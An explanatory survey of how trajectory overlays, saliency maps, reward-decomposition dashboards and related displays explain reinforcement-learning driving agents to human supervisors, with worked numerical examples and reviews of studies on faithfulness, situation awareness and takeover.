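# Visual explanations of reinforcement-learning driving agents: what trajectory overlays, saliency maps and dashboards do for understanding and intervention

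## Learned driving agents and the people who supervise them

A driving agent is a computer program that decides how a car moves, including when it slows, which gap it takes and how much room it leaves a cyclist. In a learned agent, a neural network makes some or all of these decisions, using rules learned from data or practice rather than written by an engineer. Often a person still has to watch the car and step in when it makes a mistake, which is difficult when nobody can read the rules. Visual explanations are graphics that show this supervisor some of what the agent is about to do, or why.

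A trajectory overlay draws the vehicle's planned path on the road view or on a map. A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of the input, usually a camera image, that most affected the agent's output. A dashboard shows values computed inside the agent, such as the estimated probability of "close to cyclist" or the expected reward from braking. How much any of these can help depends partly on the agent and partly on the person supervising it.

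### How an agent learns to drive

A driving agent that comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, with an oncoming van, can hang back or squeeze past. Its *policy* is the rule that selects an action based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent improves its policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. After each step it receives a number, the *reward*, and training shifts the policy towards actions that collect the most reward in the long run.

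*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) measures long-run reward by the *return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, which adds up all rewards from now on and shrinks each by a factor γ for every step of delay. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return after taking it and following the policy from then on. The *value* of a situation is the expected return from that situation under the policy.

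Suppose that γ is 0.9, that a second of normal progress earns 1 point and that a second of slowing down earns nothing. Over four seconds, hanging back is worth 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.4. Squeezing past earns a point in the first second but has a one-in-ten chance of bringing the car too close to the cyclist in the next, in which case a penalty replaces that second's point. If the designers set the penalty at 20, the Q-value of squeezing past is about 1.5 and a well-trained agent hangs back. If they set it at 5, the Q-value is about 2.9 and the agent squeezes past. A passenger couldn't tell the two agents apart until they acted. A dashboard showing both Q-values would show how close the decision was, but not whether the penalty was sensible.

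Imitation learning does not use a reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record skilled drivers and train a network to output whatever the driver did in each situation. But a small error puts the car in a situation the recorded drivers never encountered, where the network has no example to follow and makes a larger error. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this distribution shift a fundamental issue with the method. According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), agents trained by RL generalise better to novel scenes, but they are often trained on too narrow a range of traffic. They also need somebody to write the reward, which is hard for city driving.

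Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that skilled drivers are maximising some reward, and infers the reward under which their driving scores highest. Phan-Minh and colleagues used this method to build DriveIRL, a planner trained on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas, and it drove a real car on the Strip. At each moment, hand-written code proposes a set of paths, usually 50 to 150. A network gives each path τ a reward r(τ), and the modelled probability that an expert would choose that path is exp r(τ) divided by the sum of exp r over all the proposed paths. A path with one more point of reward than another is therefore about 2.7 times as probable. Training raises the probability of the path most like the one the expert took.

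Although DriveIRL is named after inverse RL, it never learns by trial and error. Atakishiyev and colleagues classify inverse RL as a form of imitation and treat RL as a second step that improves a policy against the inferred reward. DriveIRL has no second step and takes the path with the best score. A finding about people who watch such a planner is therefore close to, but not exactly, a finding about RL agents.

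### From sensors to steering

Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, divide the work of an autonomous vehicle into four stages. Perception detects the road and the objects on it, using cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner). Localisation determines the car's position. Planning chooses the route and the manoeuvres, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

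A learned planner such as DriveIRL sits between perception and control. It receives other road users as boxes with a position and a speed, not as pixels, and outputs a path for a separate controller to follow. If perception misses a pedestrian, an explanation of the planner's choice of path will not include the pedestrian, and the supervisor has to notice the omission. An overlay of the planned path shows the path the controller is meant to follow, but the car may deviate from it slightly. DriveIRL also has a hand-written safety filter that removes dangerous paths before the network scores the rest, so part of the car's caution is not learned.

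An end-to-end agent replaces the separate stages with one network that maps sensor data to steering and speed. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, this lets designers optimise the whole system for driving, but they lose the individual parts in which an engineer could trace an error. Some end-to-end networks never compute a path, so an overlay has no ready-made path to show.

### Who watches, and what they can do

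SAE International, an engineering association, defines the levels of driving automation in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Only the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3 matters much here, because it determines who must watch the road. A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed, while the driver watches for hazards, responds to them, and corrects the feature. A Level 3 feature does all of the driving under limited conditions. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must be ready to drive when the feature issues a request. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having monitored it.

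| Person | Duty while the automation drives | Ways to step in |
|---|---|---|
| Driver with a Level 2 feature | Watches road and feature throughout | Steers, brakes or switches the feature off |
| User of a Level 3 feature | Responds to a request or to an evident fault in the vehicle | Resumes driving, or brings the car to a safe stop |
| Test safety driver | Watches a prototype throughout | Slows the car or switches to manual driving |
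| Remote driver | Watches the car's path and surroundings | Steers and brakes from a distance |
| Remote assistant | Helps when a driverless car cannot proceed | Gives advice or a new path, but does not steer |
| Passenger | None | May ask the system to disengage, where the car allows it |

These people have different responsibilities when a silent failure occurs, meaning an error that comes with no warning or takeover request. A Level 2 driver is supposed to catch it. Under the standard, a Level 3 user is expected to notice a burst tyre, because anyone would feel it, but not to keep checking the planner's decisions. A display that helps someone spot a bad plan early is therefore most useful to a Level 2 driver or a test safety driver. A Level 3 user who has been reading may benefit from it only once the takeover request sounds. A passenger with no controls cannot intervene, however well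 they understand the car.

### Local, global and faithful explanations

A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why the car braked just now. A global explanation describes how the agent behaves in general, for instance that it brakes later for cyclists than for cars. The displays on a moving car are nearly all local, so the supervisor has to build a mental model, a general working idea of how the system behaves and why, from many separate moments. Global explanations are rare. Atakishiyev and colleagues found only one piece of work on end-to-end driving that they would classify as global.

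A faithful explanation identifies what determined the agent's decision. Software that analyzes a trained agent from outside can easily produce an unfaithful one, giving a reason that any driver would find natural but that played no part in the agent's computation. One way to check an explanation is to change the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes. If an experimenter erases a pedestrian from the image and the output changes from "stop" to "go", the pedestrian affected the decision.

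Another approach makes the explanation part of the decision. CW-Net, a module from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, translates a planner's internal state into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle". According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the module then forces the last part of the planner to use those concepts when it chooses what to do. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) put the concepts on a dashboard beside a map and the planned path. Faithfulness describes how well the display reflects the agent, though, so a faithful display can still confuse the person looking at it.

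### What experiments measure

The most direct measure is comprehension accuracy. The experimenter shows a scene, asks what the agent will do next or why it did what it did, and counts the correct answers. Prediction scores can overstate how much a display helps people understand the agent. Most people expect a car to stop at a red light, so they will be right about nearly any agent without having learned anything about this one. An overlay that stays on screen during the question may also give the answer away. Surprising scenes, or scenes shown without the display after a period of learning, make a harder test. Answers about the agent's reasons can be marked only if somebody knows the true reason, and if the answer key comes from an unfaithful explanation, participants earn points for repeating its mistakes.

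The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a supervisor whose car is behind a cyclist sees a van, understands that the gap is closing, and expects the two to meet in three seconds. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) applies the same levels to the car's own decisions: what it is doing, why, and what it would do in a similar case. A study needs to specify whether it tested awareness of the traffic or of the car's decisions, because a person absorbed in a dashboard may know a great deal about the agent and still miss the van.

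The best-known test is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments, asks questions at each of the three levels, and scores the answers against the truth. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews published in January 2026, reports that SAGAT detected a theoretically expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. Those are high rates, but they don't measure how large the differences were. Evidence on SAGAT's reliability is thin, and reviewers disagree over whether the freezes disturb the task. The method also can't be used on real roads, because traffic can't be frozen.

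Self-rating is far easier to run. After a drive, the participant fills in a scale such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Most of the studies covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no significant correlation between SART and SAGAT-type tests, probably because people report how confident or busy they felt. They also rate themselves higher after a drive that ended well, and they can't report a hazard they never saw. If a display raises SART scores but not scores on SAGAT-type tests, it may have raised only confidence.

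Eye tracking records where people look, for how long and how often, without interrupting them. It comes closest to measuring the first level of awareness, since it shows what a person could have perceived but not how they interpreted it. Of ten studies that compared gaze with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation for at least one gaze measure. A long look at a saliency map might mean interest or confusion, and either way the person's eyes are off the road.

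Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, on which participants rate their own effort. High workload tends to go with poor awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. Low workload is ambiguous, because a display may have made supervision easier or the supervisor may have stopped supervising.

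A takeover happens when the human resumes control by steering or braking, whether or not the car asked for it. The measured takeover time depends on when timing starts and stops. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press a button to leave a conditionally automated mode, and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The same takeovers therefore took about three seconds or seven, depending on which event ends the measurement. If the car fails without requesting a takeover, the experimenter has to decide when the error became visible and start timing then. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 systematic review, finds that studies of what affects takeover time often cannot be compared, because their set-ups differ and the influences overlap.

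Faster reactions are not always better. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers given four seconds' warning reacted sooner than drivers given seven, but took over worse. Takeover success, which usually means avoiding a collision, is closer to the supervisor's purpose, but much of it depends on the person and the scenario. In *Highly automated driving*, the main determinant was the driver's working memory, followed by visuomanual coordination and driving experience, none of which a display can provide. In an easy scenario everyone succeeds, so the effect of a good display doesn't show. Counting only collisions also misses supervisors who grab the wheel whenever the car does something unfamiliar.

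None of these outcomes can substitute for another. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. Better answers to questions about the agent give reason to expect better interventions, but that expectation still needs to be tested experimentally.

Trust and satisfaction are less direct measures of understanding. In many studies, participants report whether they liked a display, felt safe or would ride again. Those answers matter to a company that wants passengers, but a false explanation can also make a person trust a car more. A supervisor's trust is useful when it falls as the agent is about to make a mistake. A rise in average trust is not evidence of understanding without a record of whether the car deserved that trust.

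### Wizard of Oz studies

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden human or a recording stands in for the automation. For example, a researcher may drive from behind a screen while the participant watches a display, believing that the car is driving itself. Atakishiyev and colleagues mention one such study on real roads. The method lets a team test a graphic at little risk, before any agent exists to supply its data. The team can learn whether people notice the graphic, where they look and, if they have controls, when they use them.

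A study in which a hidden person drives the car provides only indirect evidence about agents trained by RL. The hidden driver brakes for the reasons people brake, so a participant who reasons about the car as if it were a person will usually be right. A learned agent can brake hard for no reason or treat a cyclist as open road, and a supervisor needs an explanation at those moments. The display in such a study is also cleaner than a real one, because the researchers decide what it highlights and there is no agent whose computation it could misrepresent. If participants do better with a hand-drawn heat map, that shows the graphic can work when its content is right. The effect of a real agent's heat map, with its noise and errors, still has to be measured.

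## How each display is produced, and whether it reflects the agent

A learned agent makes each choice by calculation, so engineers can build a display from the numbers in that calculation, or from experiments on it. Suppose that an agent trained by RL comes up behind a van parked in its lane. It can keep its lane, brake or change lane, and it estimates how much reward each action will bring in progress, safety and comfort. These are invented numbers:

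| Action | Progress | Safety | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 8 | −9 | 0 | −1 |
| Brake | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Change lane | 7 | −3 | −1 | 3 |

The totals are the Q-values. The agent changes lane because 3 is the highest.

### Trajectory overlays

An overlay is easiest to produce when the planner already chooses among complete paths. DriveIRL, the planner that drove in Las Vegas, scores every candidate path and passes the best-scoring one to the controller. A path is a list of future positions, so the display software only has to convert those positions into points on the camera image or map and connect them. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's electric-car team, describes a newer planner whose paths could be displayed the same way. One part of its network proposes several 20-step paths from camera images, and another part ranks them.

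An agent that outputs only steering and braking has no path to draw, so engineers have to produce one by simulating its driving with a model of the car. The DriveZero planner learned from an agent of this kind, called DriveRL, which Xiaomi trained by RL in simulated traffic. At each step, DriveRL outputs how fast the car's acceleration should change and how fast the front wheels' steering angle should change. A bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, converts these two numbers into the car's next position, heading and speed. The software then moves the other road users forward and feeds the new scene to DriveRL, repeating the process for 20 rounds to produce a path.

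Simulating the movement of other road users requires guessing what they will do. When DriveRL compares possible actions during a drive, its software projects everyone else forward at roughly their present acceleration and rate of turn. Xiaomi's team keeps these forecasts short because they are meant to show immediate differences in safety and comfort, not longer-term traffic interactions. An overlay built this way shows a forecast, unlike a path chosen by a planner, which is an instruction to the controller. If the parked van pulled out, the overlay might run straight through it, although the agent would respond to the van at its next decision.

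An overlay's accuracy also depends on when the software copies the planned path. DriveRL can search before it acts. It samples several alternatives to the policy's favoured action, simulates each one forward, and adds the rewards along the way to an estimate of the return after that. It replaces the favoured action only if an alternative scores higher by a fixed margin. An overlay drawn from the policy alone would therefore sometimes show a path the car was not going to take. The same would happen with any safety filter that can override the network after the overlay software has copied its output.

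In the van example, the overlay is a curve into the next lane. The supervisor sees the manoeuvre before it begins and can check the mirror for a motorcycle. But the curve would look the same if the agent were heading for an exit and its perception system had missed the van. It also doesn't show that braking was the agent's second choice, or how close the two options were.

### Saliency maps

Software colours a saliency map using a number for each part of the input. Gradient methods compute this number as the derivative of an output, such as the Q-value of changing lane, with respect to each pixel. The derivative is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the pixels, so these maps take little compute. However, a slight change in brightness is very different from removing a van from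 the scene. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, add that the change a gradient describes may have no physical meaning, which makes the maps hard to interpret.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards, as Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains. The output neuron for "change lane" begins with a relevance of 3, its Q-value. It divides this among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, which is the neuron's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. A common rule counts only positive contributions z, so that neuron j receives

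R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_n z_nk) · R_k

from the neurons k in the layer above. If two neurons contributed 4 and 2, they receive relevances of 2 and 1. The software repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose relevances again add up to 3. Because the total always equals the Q-value, maps from different moments are comparable. But the rule leaves out whatever counted against the action, and the map for "change lane" may highlight the empty lane more than the van.

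Perturbation methods change part of the input and watch what happens to the output. They need no access to the inside of the network. Greydanus and colleagues designed one for agents that play Atari video games, with the formula

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π(I) is the list of the policy's raw outputs for the image I, one per action, and I′ is the same image with one small region blurred. For each action, the software squares the difference between the two outputs, then adds the squares and halves the sum. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a grey patch adds its own edges and colours, which the network may react to. A blur mostly makes an object's location less certain.

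The software repeats this with the blur centred on every fifth pixel and fills in the gaps. An 80 × 80 image therefore takes 16 × 16, or 256, extra runs of the network. *AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a driving agent, describes this as impractical in real time. A car's cameras also produce far larger images.

Suppose that masking the van raises the score for "keep lane" from −1 to 7 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The differences are 8, 0 and 0, so the van's saliency is ½ · 8² = 32, and it appears bright on the map. The van did cause the lane change, since without it "keep lane" would have won by 7 to 3. But the supervisor can't tell this from the map, because saliency doesn't show which action's score changed or whether masking raised or lowered it. A region whose masking lowered "keep lane" by 8 would also have a saliency of 32, even though the agent would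 have changed lane with or without it.

The choice of formula can change which objects a saliency map highlights. Occlusion sensitivity, an older perturbation method, uses only the score of the chosen action. That score is 3 with or without the van, so the van would disappear from the map. SARFA, another method designed for RL agents, first converts the scores into probabilities. With the usual conversion, the probability of changing lane falls from 94% to 2% when the mask covers the van, so the van is marked as important again. SARFA then lowers the result if the mask has also changed the other actions' scores relative to each other, as it has here. All of these maps would be correct by their own definitions, but a supervisor looking at a screen could not tell which definition was in use.

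Greydanus and colleagues also draw a value map by applying the same formula to the agent's estimate of future reward. If that estimate is the best available Q-value, it rises from 3 to 7 when the van disappears, so the van scores ½ · 4² = 8. Unlike a policy map, a value map shows what makes the situation good or bad, whatever the car does next. A traffic jam that affects every action equally may therefore be prominent on the value map without having influenced the choice between actions.

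Counterfactual images are meant to show what neither map does, a changed scene in which the agent would act differently. One might show the same road without the van, labelled "keep lane". Huber trained a generator to produce such images for Atari agents. The images help only if they contain no unnecessary changes. If the generator also removes a cyclist, the viewer can't tell which removal changed the agent's action. Huber shows an image from an earlier method that had deleted Pac-Man from the maze.

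### Dashboards and reward decomposition

An ordinary Q-network would output only the totals in the van example: −1, 0 and 3. Nobody can recover the columns for progress, safety and comfort from those totals afterwards, so designers who want them on a dashboard have to split the reward before training. The method is called reward decomposition. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each type of reward c and chooses the action with the highest sum:

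Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

According to Huber, researchers first proposed this design to make learning more efficient, and others later suggested showing the separate values as an explanation. The Q-functions can share most of one network, with a separate output section for each reward type.

A dashboard can then show why one action beat another by subtracting their rows. Compared with keeping its lane, changing lane scores 1 point lower on progress, 1 lower on comfort and 6 higher on safety. Compared with braking, it scores 5 points higher on progress and 2 lower on safety. So the agent preferred changing lane to keeping its lane because of safety, and to braking because of progress. A supervisor deciding whether to hit the brake needs the comparison with braking. A dashboard that showed only the comparison with keeping the lane would make this agent look more cautious than it is.

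These bars are faithful in one important respect, because they show the numbers that the agent adds up when it chooses, but those numbers are estimates. If the perception system misses a motorcycle in the next lane, the −3 for safety will be too high, and the dashboard will display it without any sign of the error. The bars also don't connect the −9 for keeping the lane with the van. A saliency map could highlight the van, and a dashboard of concepts, like CW-Net's, could name it.

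The bars also leave out time. A safety value of −9 might come from a near-certain collision in two seconds or from small risks spread over the next minute, and a supervisor should respond differently to each. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method by estimating the expected reward of each type at each future step. The three bars become three timelines, which are more informative but harder to read at a glance.

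Current driving agents are far from having a ready-made dashboard, as DriveRL shows. Its critic, the part that estimates future reward, has a separate output for each term in the reward, and the outputs add up to the expected return. But the critic evaluates situations, not actions, so the software must simulate where each action leads before it can compare two of them. The reward also multiplies six driving-quality scores together, so how much a loss of comfort lowers the reward depends on the other five scores, and there is no natural way to divide the product into six bars that add up to it.

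Another problem is that the agent in the car is DriveZero, which learned to reproduce DriveRL's paths from camera images. Xiaomi's design discards DriveRL after training. Engineers could keep DriveRL running to show its expected rewards on a dashboard, but those would describe DriveRL's calculation, not the one that chose the path. DriveZero ranks paths using scores from a network trained to predict how a driving benchmark would grade each one. A dashboard could show those scores faithfully if it didn't label them as expected reward.

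### Testing explanations without participants

Researchers often have to interpret several displays for one agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines saliency maps, reward decomposition and an analysis of the path for an agent that steers an aircraft around a no-fly zone. The destination dominates the saliency map on the final approach, and the paper interprets this as the agent shifting its focus entirely to its goal. This interpretation is natural but needs more support than the map itself. Researchers have developed several ways to check such interpretations since 2018.

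Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This removes what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network's classification should change completely. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, a method that uses the gradient at a late layer of the network. Maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, barely changed even when every layer was random.

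Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorise answers unrelated to the content. Some methods still produced maps that outlined the object convincingly. The maps that failed these tests closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without using a trained network. On a road scene, such a map would outline the van, the kerb and the pedestrians. A supervisor would probably find it reasonable, even though it would look much the same for an agent about to hit the van.

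*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* became a standard reference, but its conclusions about particular methods are less secure than they seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. When the researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object and passed. An image with a single object in the middle is a poor test of whether a method depends on the network, because even a good method has nothing else to highlight. Passing is also weak evidence, since it shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, and such a map can still mislead.

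*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested people's interpretations of saliency maps of RL agents. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through it. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, but Atrey and colleagues found that the strength of this highlight depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen. They were testing the interpretation that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, and used a version of the game that let them move the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when it moved right, and mirroring the whole scene did not preserve it either.

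Atrey and colleagues' experiments with Amidar, a maze game, are more worrying for anyone who wants to supervise an agent. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's figure. They froze the score, randomised it, repeatedly reset it to zero or made it count down. The agent played worse to differing degrees, often dying early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed, so the map still looked normal. They also tested the impression that nearby enemies are more salient than distant ones, and found no substantial relationship between distance and saliency.

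Before running these experiments, Atrey and colleagues surveyed how other researchers used saliency maps, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them. For the van, the equivalent test is to move it to the other side of the road in a simulator, or replace it with a skip, and see whether both the map and the manoeuvre change as the explanation predicts. A supervisor on a real road can't run this test, so the developers have to run it beforehand, in enough situations to know when the map is reliable.

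Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five perturbation methods on agents trained for four Atari games. Randomising the weights of the output layer, which most directly determines the agent's choice, changed the Greydanus formula's maps surprisingly little. Huber and colleagues traced this to the formula's adding up changes for all actions. When they made it measure only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the weights.

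The van example suggests that this repair has a drawback, since a measure based on the chosen action alone gives the van a saliency of zero. The Greydanus formula responds to the van but also to anything that affects an action the agent would never have taken. For a supervisor, the most useful quantity is probably the effect on the gap between the chosen action and its closest alternative. SARFA approximates this better than the other two measures.

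Huber and colleagues also ran an insertion test. They hid the whole image, then uncovered it about 1% at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked as most important. If the ranking is right, the agent's original output should return quickly. They measured this for the value of the situation and for the advantage of the chosen action, which is how much better the action is than the situation's value alone would suggest. They ran the test with the pixels hidden by black and by random noise. No method did well throughout. Occlusion sensitivity was best for the value and SARFA for the advantage, but only if the method and the test changed the image in a similar way. Maps made with black patches scored well when the test used black, but often no better than a random ranking when it used noise.

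That result is a problem for developers, because the test partly measures whether the map and the test happen to use the same kind of patch. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a recommendation to first determine which kind of change suits the task. In driving, this could mean replacing the van with empty road that matches its surroundings instead of a black rectangle, so that the network is at least tested on the kind of image it has learned to handle.

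### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Recent research has not settled how to score a saliency map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, finds that the results of perturbation tests still depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and which output the tester measures. The same choices troubled Huber and colleagues. Other researchers have moved from individual maps to measurements over many situations. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most earlier work used saliency maps of RL agents for exploratory analysis, and instead tracks how an agent's attention develops during training.

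In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) similarly compared three RL driving agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. One agent received only penalties, for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. Another was also rewarded for progress along its route. The third agent's reward added terms for comfort, speeding and coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision. Each agent's network calculates attention weights, which determine how much each of 280 pieces of information about the scene contributes to the network's internal summary of it.

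The best recent evidence that a display of a driving agent's internals can reveal something about its reward comes from a comparison of three agents with different rewards. The agent with the route reward gave 33.5% of its attention to the planned route, the agent with only penalties gave 7.1%, and the agent with all the reward terms gave 16.4%. Their accuracy on validation scenarios was almost the same, between 96.7% and 97.4%, so a supervisor would have had trouble telling them apart by performance. Attention to other road users also tended to rise with the risk of collision.

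The 7.1% figure calls for caution because it comes from only three scenarios, compared with 50 for each of the others. The most elaborate reward added three terms at once, so the experiment can't show that the collision term alone made the agent more watchful. Benabdelouahad and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether attention explains decisions. They suggest that developers use attention to check how a reward affects the agent. Their experiments involved no human participants.

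These results also illustrate how an attention map could mislead someone in the driver's seat. In the 16 scenarios in which the agent with all the terms reacted most clearly to risk, other road users received 3.9% of its attention at low risk and 6.8% at high risk. These road users account for 40 of the 280 pieces of information, or 14%, so even at high risk they received less than half the attention they would have if it were spread evenly. Most of the rest went to road geometry. A supervisor who saw the raw map just before a collision might conclude that the agent had hardly noticed the other car, even though its attention to other road users had risen by about three quarters.

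Zhuang and colleagues changed the agent to try to make its attention easier for people to interpret. They recorded the gaze of 20 people driving in a virtual-reality simulator, trained a model to predict where people look, and used it to guide the attention of an RL agent that controlled throttle and brake. There was some reason to expect this to help performance, because *Attention Trajectories* describes earlier work in which Atari agents' attention became more like human gaze as their play improved. The guided agent learned faster and handled unfamiliar scenes better than an unguided one. In a survey of 80 people, respondents found its attention and decisions easier to understand than those of existing approaches.

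The attention weights are part of the agent's calculation, so training them changed the agent as well as its attention map. Still, training attention to resemble human gaze removes a clue that a supervisor might use. If an unguided agent attends to the sky at a junction, the supervisor can see that something may be wrong. If the guided agent makes a mistake in a later part of its network, its attention map may still look human as the car drives into the van. The survey measured how understandable the agent seemed, not whether respondents could have spotted that failure.

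Written explanations can be even further removed from the decision. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), an RL agent drives while a passenger asks it to go faster, drive more comfortably or stop. If the car seems to ignore a request, a language model writes a sentence or two to explain why. It bases the explanation on the most safety-relevant thing in a summary of the surroundings, such as a red light or a pedestrian, rather than on the driving network's Q-values, and it is instructed to use a friendly and reassuring tone. In the van example, it would probably mention the van, which would be correct. But if the agent had braked because of a shadow while a pedestrian stood on the pavement, it would probably mention the pedestrian.

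### Explaining a decision by past mistakes

All of these methods explain a decision by the present scene or by expected rewards. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traces a decision to what happened during training. The agent drove a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a crossing pedestrian in the CARLA driving simulator. It chose among nine combinations of steering and pedals five times a second. The paper classes a recorded step as a bad experience if it involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road, failing to yield or touching the edge of the lane.

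The agent stores its Q-values in a table, an older approach than using a neural network. The table lets the researchers replay the training log exactly, update by update, and change only what they want to study. They replayed it three ways: in full, without the bad experiences, and with the bad experiences but without their penalties. The agent reached its goal from 33 of 40 test starts after the full replay, and from none after either of the other two.

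The bad experiences made up about 22% of the updates in this stage of training, and Irfan and colleagues didn't test removing the same number of ordinary updates. Some of the damage may therefore come from how many updates were removed rather than which ones. The effect was also absent in three of the six training stages. The pedestrian stage is more revealing. There, the agent reached its goal from 34 starts after a full replay, 32 without the bad experiences, and only 10 when it kept them without penalties. Without the penalties, the replay still credited the risky actions with ordinary rewards, such as progress, which may have made the agent more likely to choose them.

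To explain a single decision, the method looks for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal would make the agent choose a particular alternative. In one case, the agent steered left and braked at a junction instead of driving straight on with the throttle applied. The reason was one step in training episode 435, when it had driven straight on in the same situation and left the road. Steering left and braking scored 6.14 points higher than driving straight on, but removing that experience put driving straight on ahead by 1.49. Removing only the penalty and keeping the experience in the log left steering left and braking ahead by 0.48.

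Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions, each taken shortly before one of the altered agents failed. In 46 of them, removing a particular group of bad experiences, or removing their penalties, made the trained agent choose the failing agent's action. In 25 of the 47, a single bad experience was enough. Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the decision. Atrey and colleagues called for this kind of intervention. Because the replay is exact, the intervention shows directly what the log contributed to the table.

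It was a small test of a simple agent, though. In the full task, the two best actions typically differed by only 0.009 points, so a small change could tip many decisions. The researchers also handed control to the trained agent at nine of the explained moments, when an altered agent was about to fail. It recovered in three of them, and in none without the explaining experiences, but in the other six the handover came too late to show a difference. A neural network has no table to replay, so Irfan and colleagues say the method would need estimates, whose accuracy somebody would have to check.

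They did not test the explanations on people. An explanation such as "Episode 435, straight on, left the road" could be useful to a developer, who can look up the episode and decide whether the agent learned something sensible from it. A supervisor approaching the junction has no access to the log and little time to think about the explanation. The method might help more as training material before a drive, if it could show which manoeuvres an agent avoids because of past accidents.

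### Replacing the network with readable rules

Policy distillation produces a simpler policy that people can read and that imitates the agent's neural network. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a network by RL to balance a pole on a moving cart. They then ran it with random disturbances, so the recordings would include recoveries from near-failures, and fitted a decision tree to its actions. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pole is leaning more than a certain amount. They limited the tree to seven questions per decision and added a measure that combines the pole's angle with how fast it is falling. A live display shows the pole beside the questions that led to the current action.

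Whether the displayed rules reflect the agent depends on whether the network or the tree is in control. If the network keeps control and the tree runs alongside it, the rules are an approximation and may be wrong precisely when the network does something unusual. If the tree takes over, the rules on the screen determine the action. Al-Tamari and Kadour tested the tree in control, and it kept the pole up in all 50 trials of 1,000 steps. But it could apply only a limited set of forces, and it switched rapidly between pushing left and right where the network had moved smoothly. They warn that this could wear out real machinery. In a car, it would also make the ride jerky.

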